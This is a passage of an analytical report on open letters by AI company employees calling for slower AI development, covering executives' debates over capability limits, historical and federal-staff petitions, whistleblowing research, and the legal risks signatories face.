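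The companies kept talking anyway. On 23 November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, with perplexity as the shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next. If the model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

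A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which can make a model better at its tasks without improving how well it predicts text.

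Kaplan and Pachocki both signed "Pacing the Frontier", and four months later they were arguing in public about how to measure what they wanted to limit. The letter had asked for this sort of technical work, and Schulman had hoped that companies would start on it before the government did. They have, but they haven't yet agreed on a limit.

### The letter or the break-in?

Executives had mostly changed their minds about a slowdown before the letter. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. By 16 July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis largely agreed on a rough approach to regulation, and fears about hacking had already pushed officials to improvise regulation twice that summer.

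On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and on the day of the letter he said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down so that society could prepare. When Walker Smith, a Meta engineer, signed the letter, he called the break-in "a clear and undeniable warning sign". The break-in probably helps explain both the length of the list of signatories and the reaction to it.

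The letter deserves even less credit for the executives' sudden agreement in September. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, traced that agreement to Coxon's resignation. He had also been one of more than a thousand people to sign "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier.

The letter's most visible contribution may be the word "pacing". According to thezvi, choosing it over "pause" or "slowdown" let people sign without endorsing an immediate halt. The state legislators used the word in September, and Kaplan used it in his December title. The letter also showed outsiders how widespread the worry was. Daniel Kokotajlo changed his published probabilities for how AI development will go, largely because of the letter but also because of evidence from the previous two months. Amodei would probably have called for a slowdown even without the letter, since Anthropic had asked for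 much the same thing in June.

### What the agreed text left out

Seventy of the people who signed on the first day added personal comments, which akrolsmir copied along with the list of signatories. These commenters disagree with each other far more than the statement suggests.

| Subject | Agreed text | Personal comments |
|---|---|---|
| The worst outcome | Systems that people can't understand or control | An anonymous Google employee fears a world in which their children are "wiped out" |
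| When to slow down | Society "may need the option" | David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path without a "near-future negotiated slowdown"; Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the pace is dangerous yet |
| The signatories' own employers | Every company is under competitive pressure | Swante Scholz of Google worries that "my company is contributing" to a dangerous race |
| China | No mention | Michael Thiessen of Google wants to work with China; Alex Zhao of OpenAI sees an arms race with China as the larger threat |
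| State power | The US government should support an international effort | Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now; Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI is "deeply wary" of how governments might use AI |

At least five of the comments mention human survival or extinction, which the agreed text never does. The drafters also left out doubts. Danny Sawyer, a scientist at Google DeepMind, thought that careless pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted somebody to plan it properly. The commenters made up only 6% of signatories and probably had stronger opinions than the rest.

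Some of the comments also contain more information for outsiders than the statement does. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. An anonymous colleague wrote that people inside the companies are debating whether AI will advance itself beyond our control "in two years or four".

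Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, accused the drafters of playing down the danger. He said a reader might take "emerging risks" to mean more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, its engineers wouldn't begin a joint statement by praising its effect on commuting. In reply, thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought the drafters were right to make it so deliberately, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures, and fewer from important people.

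That is probably true, but an official who reads the list can't tell how many signatories want a slowdown next year and how many just want a contingency plan.

### Did the companies absorb the dissent?

A letter that executives sign may mainly serve their companies. Four days before the executives' letter appeared, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argued that Amodei's warnings "conveniently crush his competition". On this theory, the leading companies want rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Trump and his allies also dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

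Pacing would be an odd way to suppress competition, though, because a limit on the most advanced systems would bind the leaders first and give slower rivals time to catch up. Expensive tests and licences would protect the leaders better, and the statement is vague enough to allow those too. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained more specifically that technology companies often take one position in public and pay lobbyists to argue the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI has, however, backed an auditing bill in California.

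The charge that management absorbed its staff's dissent is harder to answer. OpenAI helped to word the statement, which contains no demands on the company. An employee who signed it may have felt that she had done her part, and a journalist could reasonably report that she and her employer agreed. The statement omits Scholz's worry about what his own company was doing, which he expressed only under his own name. Managers need not have planned this, because a text that both a chief executive and a worried engineer can sign will tend to leave out whatever they disagree about.

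The main argument in the letter's favour is that executives made it safe to sign, although 267 people still hid their names on the first day. At least three of the named signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter, William Saunders, Daniel Ziegler and Neel Nanda, also signed this one. When signing is safe, outsiders can also see how many people are at least somewhat worried, which they can't learn from a letter that is risky to sign and has thirteen signatories.

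Executives also gave governments a useful signal by signing, because officials usually expect industry leaders to fight regulation. Voters seem fairly receptive to the executives' warnings. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited a poll in which 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". The administration knew that executives supported the letter and still said no. Their support probably helped the letter put its subject on the agenda but made it less useful for exposing problems inside a particular company.

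Executive support also did not protect staff who later went further. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni signed the text in July, when OpenAI endorsed it. The company later fired them, and in October they wrote their own, much sharper letter.

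## What does the record outside AI companies show?

Most open letters from AI employees are so recent that their eventual outcomes are unknown. Other fields have older cases, and researchers there have studied thousands of whistleblowers, though very few of those people wrote open letters.

### The Szilard petition

In the spring of 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, worried that using the bomb on Japan would set off an arms race. He arranged to see President Roosevelt, who died before they could meet. The White House then sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who listened but disagreed. In June the Franck Report, written by a committee at Szilard's laboratory in Chicago, proposed that the US first demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island. Four senior physicists who advised the government concluded that no demonstration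 was likely to end the war.

Szilard then turned to a petition. His first draft, dated 3 July, asked President Truman not to use the bomb in that phase of the war. The final version, two weeks later, asked for less and attracted more signatures, 70 in all. It asked that the US use the bomb only if it had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

Because the bomb was secret, Szilard's petition had to go through official channels. It reached General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, on 25 July. Groves kept it for a week before passing it to the War Department. Truman was in Germany then, and there is no evidence that he saw it. The US bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, the army classified it.

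The petition was not an open letter while it could still have made a difference, and it changed neither the decision nor what the public knew. Its signatories had little leverage because publishing it would have been a crime and the Chicago laboratory had already finished most of its share of the work.

When Arthur Compton, who oversaw the laboratory, forwarded the petition, he included a poll of 150 laboratory scientists that officials could weigh against it. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily, but another 46% chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender. An official could read this as 61% support for using the bomb in Japan, although the question didn't say whether a demonstration meant destroying a city.

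The Chicago scientists had more success once they could speak in public. In late 1945 they lobbied against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge. They had many allies by then, so they don't deserve all the credit.

### Three letters by US federal staff

In the summer of 2025, staff at five US agencies published letters against the Trump administration's cuts and policy changes. *Hundreds of Science Agency Employees Criticize Changes Under Trump* (Zhang, 2025) describes the first four, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), NASA and the National Science Foundation. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published theirs in August. The letters from NIH, FEMA and the EPA have the best-documented aftermath.

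| | NIH, 9 June | FEMA, 25 August | EPA, 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier complaints | Many staff had gone to the leadership | The letter describes none | The letter describes none |
| Demand | Five requests to the director | Four requests to Congress | A general call to "correct course" |
| Initial signatories | Over 300 | 192 | About 270 |
| Punishment | Paid leave for one person | Eight months' paid leave for 14 | Suspensions and up to 20 dismissals |
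| Related changes | Many grants restored, often by court order | Spending rule scrapped; staff cuts ruled unlawful | None known |

The NIH letter was the most carefully tailored to its recipient. The agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, had co-written an open letter against Covid lockdowns in 2020, and his staff modelled theirs on it. 27 UNIHTED's *The Bethesda Declaration* (2025) quotes his remark that "Dissent is the very essence of science". Each complaint ends with something he could do, such as restoring grants cancelled for political reasons or reinstating essential staff. The letter also explains why the cancellations saved less than they seemed to. If NIH stops a $5 million study when it is 80% complete, it saves $1 million and wastes the $4 million it has already spent.

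Bhattacharya met some of the signatories in July 2025. A year after the letter, Adams, Anjos Breeden and colleagues complained in the sequel to *The Bethesda Declaration* that he had largely ignored what they told him. By then, NIH had lost more than 4,400 people, about a fifth of its workforce, according to Government Executive's *A year after sounding the alarm* (2026). It had reinstated thousands of grants, often under court order, but more than 1,000 were still cancelled. A spokesperson said Bhattacharya remained open to talking with the signatories.

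One change does closely match a complaint in the letter. The signatories warned that NIH was halting clinical trials so abruptly that some participants were left with implanted devices that nobody was monitoring. NIH later allowed requests for money to close cancelled studies in an orderly way. The signatories may have helped bring this about, but so may the affected researchers and patients, who presumably complained too.

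FEMA's staff objected to a more specific policy. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, insisted on personally approving every contract, grant and mission assignment above $100,000. In Stand Up for Science's *The FEMA Katrina Declaration*, the staff charged that this delayed help by up to 72 hours during the July 2025 floods in Kerrville, Texas. They also cited a law Congress passed after Hurricane Katrina, which forbids the secretary to substantially reduce the agency's capabilities. Of the 192 signatories, 154 withheld their names.

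The next day, the department put on leave the 14 current employees who had given their names. It also ordered them not to contact anyone at work, according to Lawyers for Good Government's *FEMA Whistleblowers Reinstated* (2025). FEMA called them back in December. Hours after CNN reported their return, the department sent them home again and blamed the return on "bureaucrats acting outside their authority" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

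After Noem lost her job, her successor, Markwayne Mullin, scrapped the $100,000 rule on 1 April 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process*, 2026). At the end of April, FEMA closed its investigation and reinstated all 14 employees. One of them said she felt "pretty vindicated" (Associated Press report in Arab News, *Trump's new DHS head reverses course*, 2026). The agency also reminded them to send any media requests through its leadership (Bloomberg Government, *FEMA Reinstates Staff Who Criticized Trump Cuts to Agency*, 2026). In September, a federal judge ruled that the administration's plan to halve FEMA's workforce violated the protections Congress had given the agency (Williams, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half*, 2026).

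Much of the letter's apparent success might have happened without it. The New York Times had reported on delays caused by the spending rule four days before the letter appeared, and Democratic Senate staff later wrote a report on the rule. *Letter to Secretary Mullin from U.S. Senators Welch and Kim* (2026) cites both. The employees' letter probably mattered most as political cover for a new secretary who wanted to distance himself from his predecessor. When Mullin reinstated the signatories, FEMA was still part of the department they had asked Congress to remove it from.

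### The reprisals at the EPA

The EPA letter went to the agency's head, Lee Zeldin. The text in PEER's *Declaration of Dissent* (2025) lists five concerns, including a plan to break up the agency's research office and move its scientists elsewhere. It also accuses Zeldin of leaving staff without recourse by cancelling their union agreements. Unlike the NIH letter, it does not list decisions for him to reverse.

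Zeldin's agency replied that the letter misled the public and that the signatories were a small fraction of its staff. Less than three weeks after the letter, Zeldin announced a plan to eliminate the research office, according to Physics World.

*Former EPA staff sue over First Amendment firings* (Kaeding, 2026) reports that the EPA acted against employees who had signed an open letter, despite advice from its own officials. On 1 July the head of the ethics office found that the signatories were "simply exercising their First Amendment rights". The next day an agency lawyer advised against any action over the letter. The EPA put about 140 signatories on leave on 3 July. On 28 August the same lawyer warned that dismissals could look like illegal retaliation, and the next day the agency fired two biologists from its laboratory in Duluth.

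The biologists were still on probation, so they had no right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. Their lawyers argue that the EPA chose probationary employees for that reason, since most signatories with stronger protection got a two-week suspension or a reprimand. In its *Redacted Termination Notice* (2025) to another signatory, the EPA argued that it need not tolerate actions that "undermine the Agency's decisions". By that reasoning, almost any public dissent could be grounds for dismissal.

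Counts of the punishments differ. In September 2025 the union reported that the EPA had suspended about 100 employees and dismissed nine probationers, and was preparing to dismiss six more people, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* (2025). In a June 2026 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), 22 senators put the number of dismissed employees at 20, seven of them on probation, and asked Zeldin to reverse all the dismissals.

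The legal cases have moved slowly. Six of the dismissed staff appealed to the Board in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Fired EPA Employees File First Amendment Challenges at MSPB*, 2025), and their appeal was still pending the following May. Seven former staff filed lawsuits in the summer of 2026. The union also sued in September, alleging that EPA leaders ended its contract partly to make the signatories easier to discipline (Wagner, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*, 2026).

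After the EPA put the first group of signers on leave, more staff asked, "Can I still sign?", and the total reached 620, according to Labor Notes' *Environmental Protection Agency Workers Investigated for Defending Its Mission*. Most of the newcomers stayed anonymous. The punishment seems to have both angered and frightened people.

### Same president, different bosses

These letters are useful to compare because federal employees wrote all of them within three months and made similar complaints. The EPA dismissed staff, while NASA and the National Science Foundation punished nobody, and NIH put one person on paid leave for about six months and then took them back. YubaNet (2026) published this comparison by PEER (Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility), a non-profit helping to represent the dismissed EPA staff. PEER has an interest in making the EPA look extreme, but the pattern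 is hard to dispute.

The most likely explanation is that each agency's leaders made their own choice. FEMA treated the same 14 people as suspects until the secretary changed, and then as colleagues. Signatories at one AI company therefore can't learn much from how a rival treated its own critics, and a change of chief executive could raise or lower the risk of having signed an old letter. Quoting a leader's promises back to him doesn't reliably help, since the EPA signatories also tried that with Zeldin.

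Federal staff were also in an unusually weak position because their employer wanted fewer of them. According to the FEMA letter, a third of the agency's full-time staff had left that year, partly through schemes that encouraged them to go. Threatening to resign from such an agency gives staff little leverage. Researchers whom an AI company is paying millions to keep have much more, so they may be able to achieve more than the federal cases suggest. However, federal staff had constitutional arguments and an appeals board that private employees lack.

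### Who exposes wrongdoing, and whom they tell first

Research on whistleblowing covers far more cases, but most of it is about fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

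Employees exposed fraud more often where they had more chances to be paid for it. US law lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of what the government recovers. These chances are more common in health care, because the government buys so much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in other industries. But 82% of the employees who were named said they had been fired, forced out or moved to different duties.

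The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, published newer figures in its 2024 *Report to the Nations*, based on a survey of investigators about 1,921 cases worldwide. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and employees supplied 52% of the tips, so employees exposed about 22% of the cases. Many of the cases were thefts from the employer, though. A company usually wants to know about theft, but it may be less receptive to a warning that its most valuable product isn't safe to release.

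Employees usually raise concerns internally before going outside the company. The Ethics Resource Center, a US non-profit, surveyed about 4,700 American workers in 2011. Of those who had reported misconduct, only 18% ever reported it outside the company, and 84% of that group had tried an internal channel first. In 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission reported that about 83% of the current and former employees who had received its whistleblower awards had raised their concerns internally or had understood that managers already knew about the violation. The 83% can therefore include employees who never raised their concerns internally.

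These surveys make it less surprising that all six of AIWI's named whistleblowers tried internal channels. They also suggest that a letter-writer who had never complained internally would be an exception, though none of them measures how many people in AI companies try internal channels.

*Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (2013), by the British charity Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, examined 1,000 calls to the charity's advice line. In 74% of cases, callers said that nobody had done anything about the wrongdoing, and 60% reported no response from management, good or bad. Alex Turner's unanswered emails at Google were evidently not unusual. But people whose managers promptly fix a problem don't need to call an advice line, so these percentages must exaggerate how often internal complaints fail.

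### When whistleblowing works

In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), the management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli proposed counting whistleblowing as successful only if the wrongdoing stops within a reasonable time and at least partly because of the report. This strict definition is close to asking whether the disputed decision changed, but it also requires that the report helped cause the change.

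They expected whistleblowers to do better if they were credible and powerful, had convincing evidence of something clearly illegal, and complained to someone with the power to act. They also expected an organisation to resist harder if it depended on the wrongdoing. By these standards, the tester with the cyberattack results has a poor chance of success, since the release may be lawful and the company's income depends on it. She could improve her chances by recruiting senior colleagues, and a letter is one way to do that.

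Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied whether hotlines help the company itself, using records from the largest hotline provider on roughly 1,000 US public companies. Companies whose staff reported more had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines later. They reported in a 2018 Harvard Business Review article that when use of the system rose by one standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread between companies, pending lawsuits were 6.9% lower and settlements 20.4% lower over three years.

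Nobody assigned hotlines to these companies at random, so well-run companies may get both more reports and fewer lawsuits. The result is still a reason not to treat a busy hotline as a bad sign. It is less useful for AI safety, because most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment or theft, which happen often enough to count. A company could handle thousands of these well and mishandle its only report about a model that helps people build weapons. No lawsuit would appear in the data if that model caused no disaster for five years.

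Jaron Wilde came closer to measuring a change in conduct in a 2017 article in The Accounting Review. He studied companies whose employees had complained to the US labour department of retaliation for reporting financial misconduct. Compared with similar companies, they became less likely to misreport their accounts, and the effect lasted at least two years. Researchers can check a company's old accounts against known rules, but they have no equivalent way to tell whether an AI lab has become more careful.

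Surveys about what people would do are a weaker guide still. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people and found that personal and workplace characteristics predicted people's intention to report better than whether they had actually reported. That is a reason to be cautious about the support for a pause in Movchan's survey of AI workers, since saying yes to a pollster is much easier than signing an open letter.

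### Counting protests by technology workers

In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, first published in 2021, Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan examined a decade of AI-related protests using the archive of Collective Action in Tech, a project that records protests by technology workers. They divided the handling of an AI harm into three steps: somebody identifies it, somebody with authority decides what it means, and the organisation responds. Workers often protest because they disagree about the second step. At Google, for example, staff and managers knew what Project Maven was but disagreed about whether it was acceptable.

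Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also found that workers justify their right to a say in three ways. Some say they are subject to the system, as warehouse workers are when an algorithm sets their pace. Others claim control over what they make, as the Maven engineers did. The rest point to their close knowledge of how a system behaves. Safety letters usually rely on this third claim, which is the hardest for outsiders to check.

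Their work explains who protests and on what grounds better than it measures how often protest succeeds. An archive of public actions can't include complaints that managers settled privately. It also combines actions that put pressure on a company in different ways, such as a strike by drivers and a letter from research scientists.

### What never gets counted

An invented example shows how much a public archive could mislead. Suppose technology workers have 1,000 serious disputes with their managers in a year, and managers settle 300 of them internally. Staff publish a letter in 100 of the remaining 700, and the company gives way in 20 cases. If newspapers cover all 20 successes but only 20 of the 80 failures, an archive built from their coverage will contain 40 letters, half of them successful, although the true success rate is 20%. It will also omit all 300 internal settlements.

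News coverage doesn't always favour successful letters. A 2022 open letter at SpaceX became famous because the company fired employees behind it. But letters that a company ignores, or that organisers abandon after collecting few signatures, are likely to go unrecorded. Quiet successes come to light mostly by accident. Turner, for example, mentioned Google's abandoned drone bid only in passing.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to find new auditors, who had good reason to search the old books for trouble. It assumes that these auditors and other suspicious outsiders found nearly all the existing fraud, and that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other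 companies. Under those assumptions, if former Andersen clients had three times as much detected fraud as other companies, the other companies must have been hiding two frauds for every one exposed.

So even the best data on fraud leave out most of it. AI safety concerns are probably harder to count, because two honest experts can disagree about whether the same test results show anything to report, and a new auditor could not settle that by checking the records again.

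### What a sound study would compare

A good study would record each disputed decision at the time staff first objected, including the cases where nobody went public. In the invented example, internal complaints succeeded in 30% of disputes and letters in 20%, but this doesn't show that letters are worse, because staff wrote them only after the internal route had failed, so their cases were harder from the start. The fair comparison is with the other 600 disputes in which internal escalation failed and nobody published a letter. If companies gave way in 60 of those (10%), letters raised the chance of success by ten percentage points, provided the two groups were otherwise alike.

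Cases with and without a letter probably wouldn't be comparable, because staff are more likely to write when they have many supporters or when a rival has already given in, and either could change the result without a letter. Researchers could get round this by using the private pledges that organisers collect. If several organisers promise to publish only once they have 100 names, a letter that stalled at 97 should be much like one that reached 103. Comparing many near misses with letters that barely made it would isolate the effect of publication quite well. Organisers would have to share their records of unpublished letters, with the names removed.

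The researchers would also need to define success in advance, based on what the signatories asked for, and measure it more than once because the outcome can change. The FEMA letter looked like a failure for seven months, and the Maven protesters' ban on weapons work looked like a success for almost seven years. The researchers should track what happens to the people as well as the policy, including those who refused to sign and those who complained internally and then left.

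The largest obstacle to measuring whether open letters work may be the small number of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, at the usual standard of statistical significance, a study would need about 200 disputes with a letter and 200 without. AI employees haven't written nearly that many letters. Researchers would have to include disputes at hospitals, government agencies and engineering firms, and then work out how much the results apply to an AI company deciding whether to release a model.

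## What do signatories risk, and what protects them?

No AI company is known to have fired someone for signing an open letter about AI safety. The three researchers who criticised OpenAI in October 2026 had already lost their jobs when they wrote. But the Environmental Protection Agency and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now owns a frontier AI developer, each dismissed staff over a letter. The SpaceX engineers spent more than three years trying to use the law meant to protect American workers who protest together.

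### The SpaceX letter

In June 2022 a group of SpaceX employees posted an open letter to the company's executives in an internal channel that had more than 2,600 members, according to *SpaceX employees decry Elon Musk's 'embarrassing' behavior*. The letter concerned Musk's public conduct rather than AI safety, especially Twitter posts that the employees found disparaging and sexually charged. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Fires Employees Over Letter Critical of CEO Musk* (2022) reported that they wanted SpaceX to condemn his behaviour and distance itself from his "personal brand".

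SpaceX reacted within days, and eight engineers lost their jobs. The company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told staff that it had investigated the letter and fired "a number of employees involved". She said the letter had made colleagues feel "uncomfortable, intimidated and bullied and/or angry", according to The Drive's *SpaceX Employees Ask Company To 'Condemn' Elon Musk's Tweets*.

That November they took their case to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the main US law on workers' rights to organise and protest. In January 2024 one of its regional directors issued a complaint, which is roughly a prosecutor's charge and requires a preliminary finding that the case has merit. *SpaceX workers who criticized CEO Elon Musk* (Eidelson and Grush, 2024) reported allegations that SpaceX had interrogated and spied on workers, had threatened to fire people who acted together,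 and had told staff through managers that the eight lost their jobs because of the letter. If true, the last allegation would have helped the engineers a great deal, since an employer's motive is usually the hardest thing to prove. SpaceX replied that the engineers had broken company policies.

Even a complete victory would have brought only modest remedies. The NLRB can order a company to reinstate workers and pay their lost wages, but it can't impose punitive damages and generally can't hold executives personally liable.

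No NLRB judge heard the evidence. The day after the complaint, SpaceX sued the NLRB, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional because the president could not freely remove its members and judges. A federal appeals court halted the NLRB's case and in August 2025 held that SpaceX was probably right, according to Law360's *What's Next After NLRB Dismissal Of SpaceX Suit* (2026).

SpaceX also argued that it was a carrier, like an airline, and so came under the Railway Labor Act, a separate law for railway and airline workers. The NLRB's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, rejected this. After President Trump fired her in January 2025, SpaceX asked again, and her successor referred the question to the National Mediation Board, which administers the railway law. The board agreed with SpaceX in January 2026 (*53 NMB No. 8*). It reasoned that rockets pass through the same airspace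 as airliners on their way up, that the company's website invites anyone to enquire about a launch, and that SpaceX carries letters to astronauts under its contracts with NASA.

On 9 February the NLRB dismissed the engineers' case for lack of jurisdiction. Bloomberg's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026) explained that workers covered by the railway law have no equivalent right to protest collectively about their conditions. More than three and a half years after SpaceX fired the engineers, the agency had not decided whether the firings were legal.

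The engineers still have a lawsuit under California law, which accuses SpaceX and Musk of harassment and retaliation. SpaceX tried to move it into private arbitration, as their employment agreements provided. A federal appeals court refused on 10 November (Brittain, 2026, *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*), in a 2-1 decision (Holland, 2026, *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX's arbitration clauses*). The engineers won that ruling because a federal law lets people take sexual harassment disputes to court even if they agreed to arbitration. That law would not help an employee whose letter was about an unsafe model. With the same contract, she would probably have to argue her case in private.

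### Does the ruling reach Musk's AI staff?

SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, about a week before the NLRB dropped the case, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, which no longer exists as a separate legal entity, according to dev.ua's *Elon Musk liquidated xAI and created SpaceXAI*. The people who train the chatbot Grok therefore seem to work for a company that the NLRB says it can't oversee.

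The dismissal letter states that the NLRB "lacks jurisdiction over the Employer", which taken literally means everyone at SpaceX. The opinion behind it is narrower: the National Mediation Board found that the railway law covers SpaceX "and its employees involved in space transportation operations". In a footnote, the Board discussed a 1963 appeals court ruling that the law did not cover staff at a nuclear research station maintained by the airline Pan Am, because they had nothing to do with its transport business. The Board added that nobody had made this argument about the eight engineers, who worked on rockets.

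An engineer who tests Grok could raise it, and she would have a good case. But neither agency is known to have ruled on AI staff, and she could not sue by herself, because under the main labour law only the NLRB's general counsel can bring such a case. Bloomberg took the dismissal as a sign that the agency would avoid SpaceX in future.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a California lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reported that his warnings included the risk that Grok could spread information about weapons. Kim's allegations concern complaints he made internally, not an open letter.

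### Sit-ins at Google and Microsoft

Other technology companies have fired protesting staff in larger numbers, but mostly for what they did on company property. On 16 April 2024, Google employees who opposed Project Nimbus, the cloud contract with the Israeli government, occupied offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and had fired about 50 within a week. It said all of them had taken part in the disruption, while the organisers said some had only been bystanders.

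A month later, Google DeepMind employees signed an internal letter that was partly about the same contract. There are no reports that Google fired anyone for signing it.

Microsoft fired four employees in August 2025 after protests against its ties to Israel. The National's *Microsoft fires four workers after protests against its ties to Israel* (2025) reports that two had joined a sit-in at the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The newspaper Dawn reported that the other two were among protesters who had set up encampments at the company's headquarters. Microsoft cited serious breaches of its policies and "significant safety concerns".

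US law gives little help to people who occupy an office. The Supreme Court decided in 1939 that a company could fire workers who had seized its factory, even though the company had itself broken labour law. Microsoft punished much milder conduct in October 2024, when it fired two employees who had organised a lunchtime vigil at its headquarters without permission, according to *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024). A company may therefore treat signing a letter differently from handing out copies in its lobby.

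### Money, secrets, visas and careers

An employee who loses her job usually loses her unvested shares too. If an engineer receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years and is fired after 18 months, she keeps $1.5 million and loses $2.5 million. OpenAI's old exit agreements are the documented case of a company threatening vested shares. No AI company is known to have cancelled shares because their owner signed a letter.

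Signatories also fear lawsuits over confidential information, but none have been sued yet. When AI companies sue over secrets, it is usually because they think someone has taken them to a competitor. In August 2025, for example, xAI accused a former engineer of stealing trade secrets before joining OpenAI. Open letters reveal so little that there is seldom anything to sue over. A signatory who published test results would be taking a much bigger risk.

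In the nearest case involving a critic, an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, to stop promoting her memoir about the company in March 2025 because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left. The publisher, which had not signed the agreement, continued to sell the book.

Employees on a US work visa may have to leave the country if they are fired. Someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them, change their immigration status or leave. Abdo Mohamed, one of the two people Microsoft fired over the vigil, came from Egypt and said he had two months to find a job or face deportation. No similar case involving a safety letter is publicly known, perhaps because visa holders don't sign them.

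Career damage is the hardest risk to document, because a company that rejects an applicant doesn't have to explain why. Many of the AI workers in the Movchan survey feared an industry blacklist, but nobody has shown that one exists. At least one case is evidence against a blacklist, since Neel Nanda signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name and was still in a position to sign "Pacing the Frontier" two years later. But a junior engineer is more vulnerable than a famous researcher like Nanda.

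There is better evidence that protesters can lose influence without losing their jobs. Meredith Whittaker helped organise the Maven letter at Google and then a walkout in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The following April, she told colleagues that Google had said she must give up her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Claire Stapleton, another organiser of the walkout, said her manager had told her she would lose half her team. Google denied retaliating against either, and both left that year. An outsider can't tell whether the Maven letter, the walkout or an ordinary reorganisation caused these changes, so a company can sideline a critic this way at little legal risk.

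### How US labour law treats a letter

The First Amendment limits the government, so it doesn't stop a private company from firing people for what they say. The SpaceX engineers relied on Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which gives employees a right to "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union.

An open letter easily meets the first part, because concerted activity only requires employees to act together, or one to act on behalf of others. The second part is harder to meet. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that employees may take their case to legislators and the public, but their appeal must still be reasonably linked to their interests as employees. The SpaceX letter had such a link because it asked the company to enforce its own policies on harassment at work.

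A letter about danger to the public may not be protected by US labor law. In 2004 the NLRB ruled that the law did not protect two nursing home employees who had called a state hotline because the building was dangerously hot for the patients. It reasoned that they had acted for the patients' sake and not to improve their own working conditions. The tester with the cyberattack results is in much the same position. She wants to protect the people who depend on power stations and hospitals, and releasing the model would not change her own working conditions.

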